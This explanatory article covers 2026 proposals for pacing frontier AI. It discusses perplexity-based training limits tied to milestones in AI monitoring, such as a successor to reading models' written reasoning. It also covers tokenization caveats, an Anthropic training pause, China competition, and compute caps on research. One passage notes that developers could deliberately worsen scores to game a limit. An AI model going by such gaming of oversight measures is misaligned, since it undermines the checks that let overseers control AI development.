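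A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had suggested measuring progress towards such limits by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's researchers began solving one open mathematical problem after another with a later model that scored about 0.76.

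Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If these scores use natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would score 0.69. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone could be, for example, a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

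Developers may not have long to agree on obligations. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one.

Developers can check a model's perplexity before release, just as they can check the length of an encryption key. Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve, including results for three unreleased models. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warned that the measure has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make its model much more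 capable while staying above the perplexity limit.

The scores are also not directly comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the average score per piece (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim, 2026). If one company's system produced one and a half times as many pieces, two equally good predictors might score 0.75 and 0.50. Averaging per character instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman raised the harder problem that a developer could deliberately worsen its score without losing any ability it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

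Even a perfect measure would leave open where the limit should be, as key length did for encryption.

### Who gains, who is left out, and whether slowing is enough

Many critics doubt the companies' motives. After Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Others suspect that a company near the front wants the law to slow the companies behind it. A shared slowdown would help preserve a leader's advantage. But a waiting period most restricts a company with a powerful new model and highly automated research, which describes Anthropic better than it describes a start-up.

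The training delay may also have slowed Anthropic less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. One of the unreleased models on Anthropic's curve dates from November and has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. However, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, which is harder to explain as a normal break between training runs.

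The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This is evidence that a short delay need not frighten shareholders, but investors who expected growth to resume in January had little reason to sell.

Foreign competitors are a more serious difficulty. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 126-day delay would use up a third to two-thirds of such a lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and better security against theft. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that China would join a coordinated pause and quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

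Some advocates want a full halt. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume work as slowly as he could without losing the lead. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits of AI.

They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time, and Lifland thinks the world needs many years.

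Lifland and Stein-Perlman favour a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This would slow the improvement in algorithms that continues even when training is delayed. In Cotra's simple model, halving the computing available for experiments would cut research output by about 29 percent. The cap needs no test of any model's abilities, but inspectors would have to know which computing counts as research. Anthropic withdrew from METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing between safety and other research, so a cap would probably need a law that lets inspectors see companies' records of how they divide their computing.
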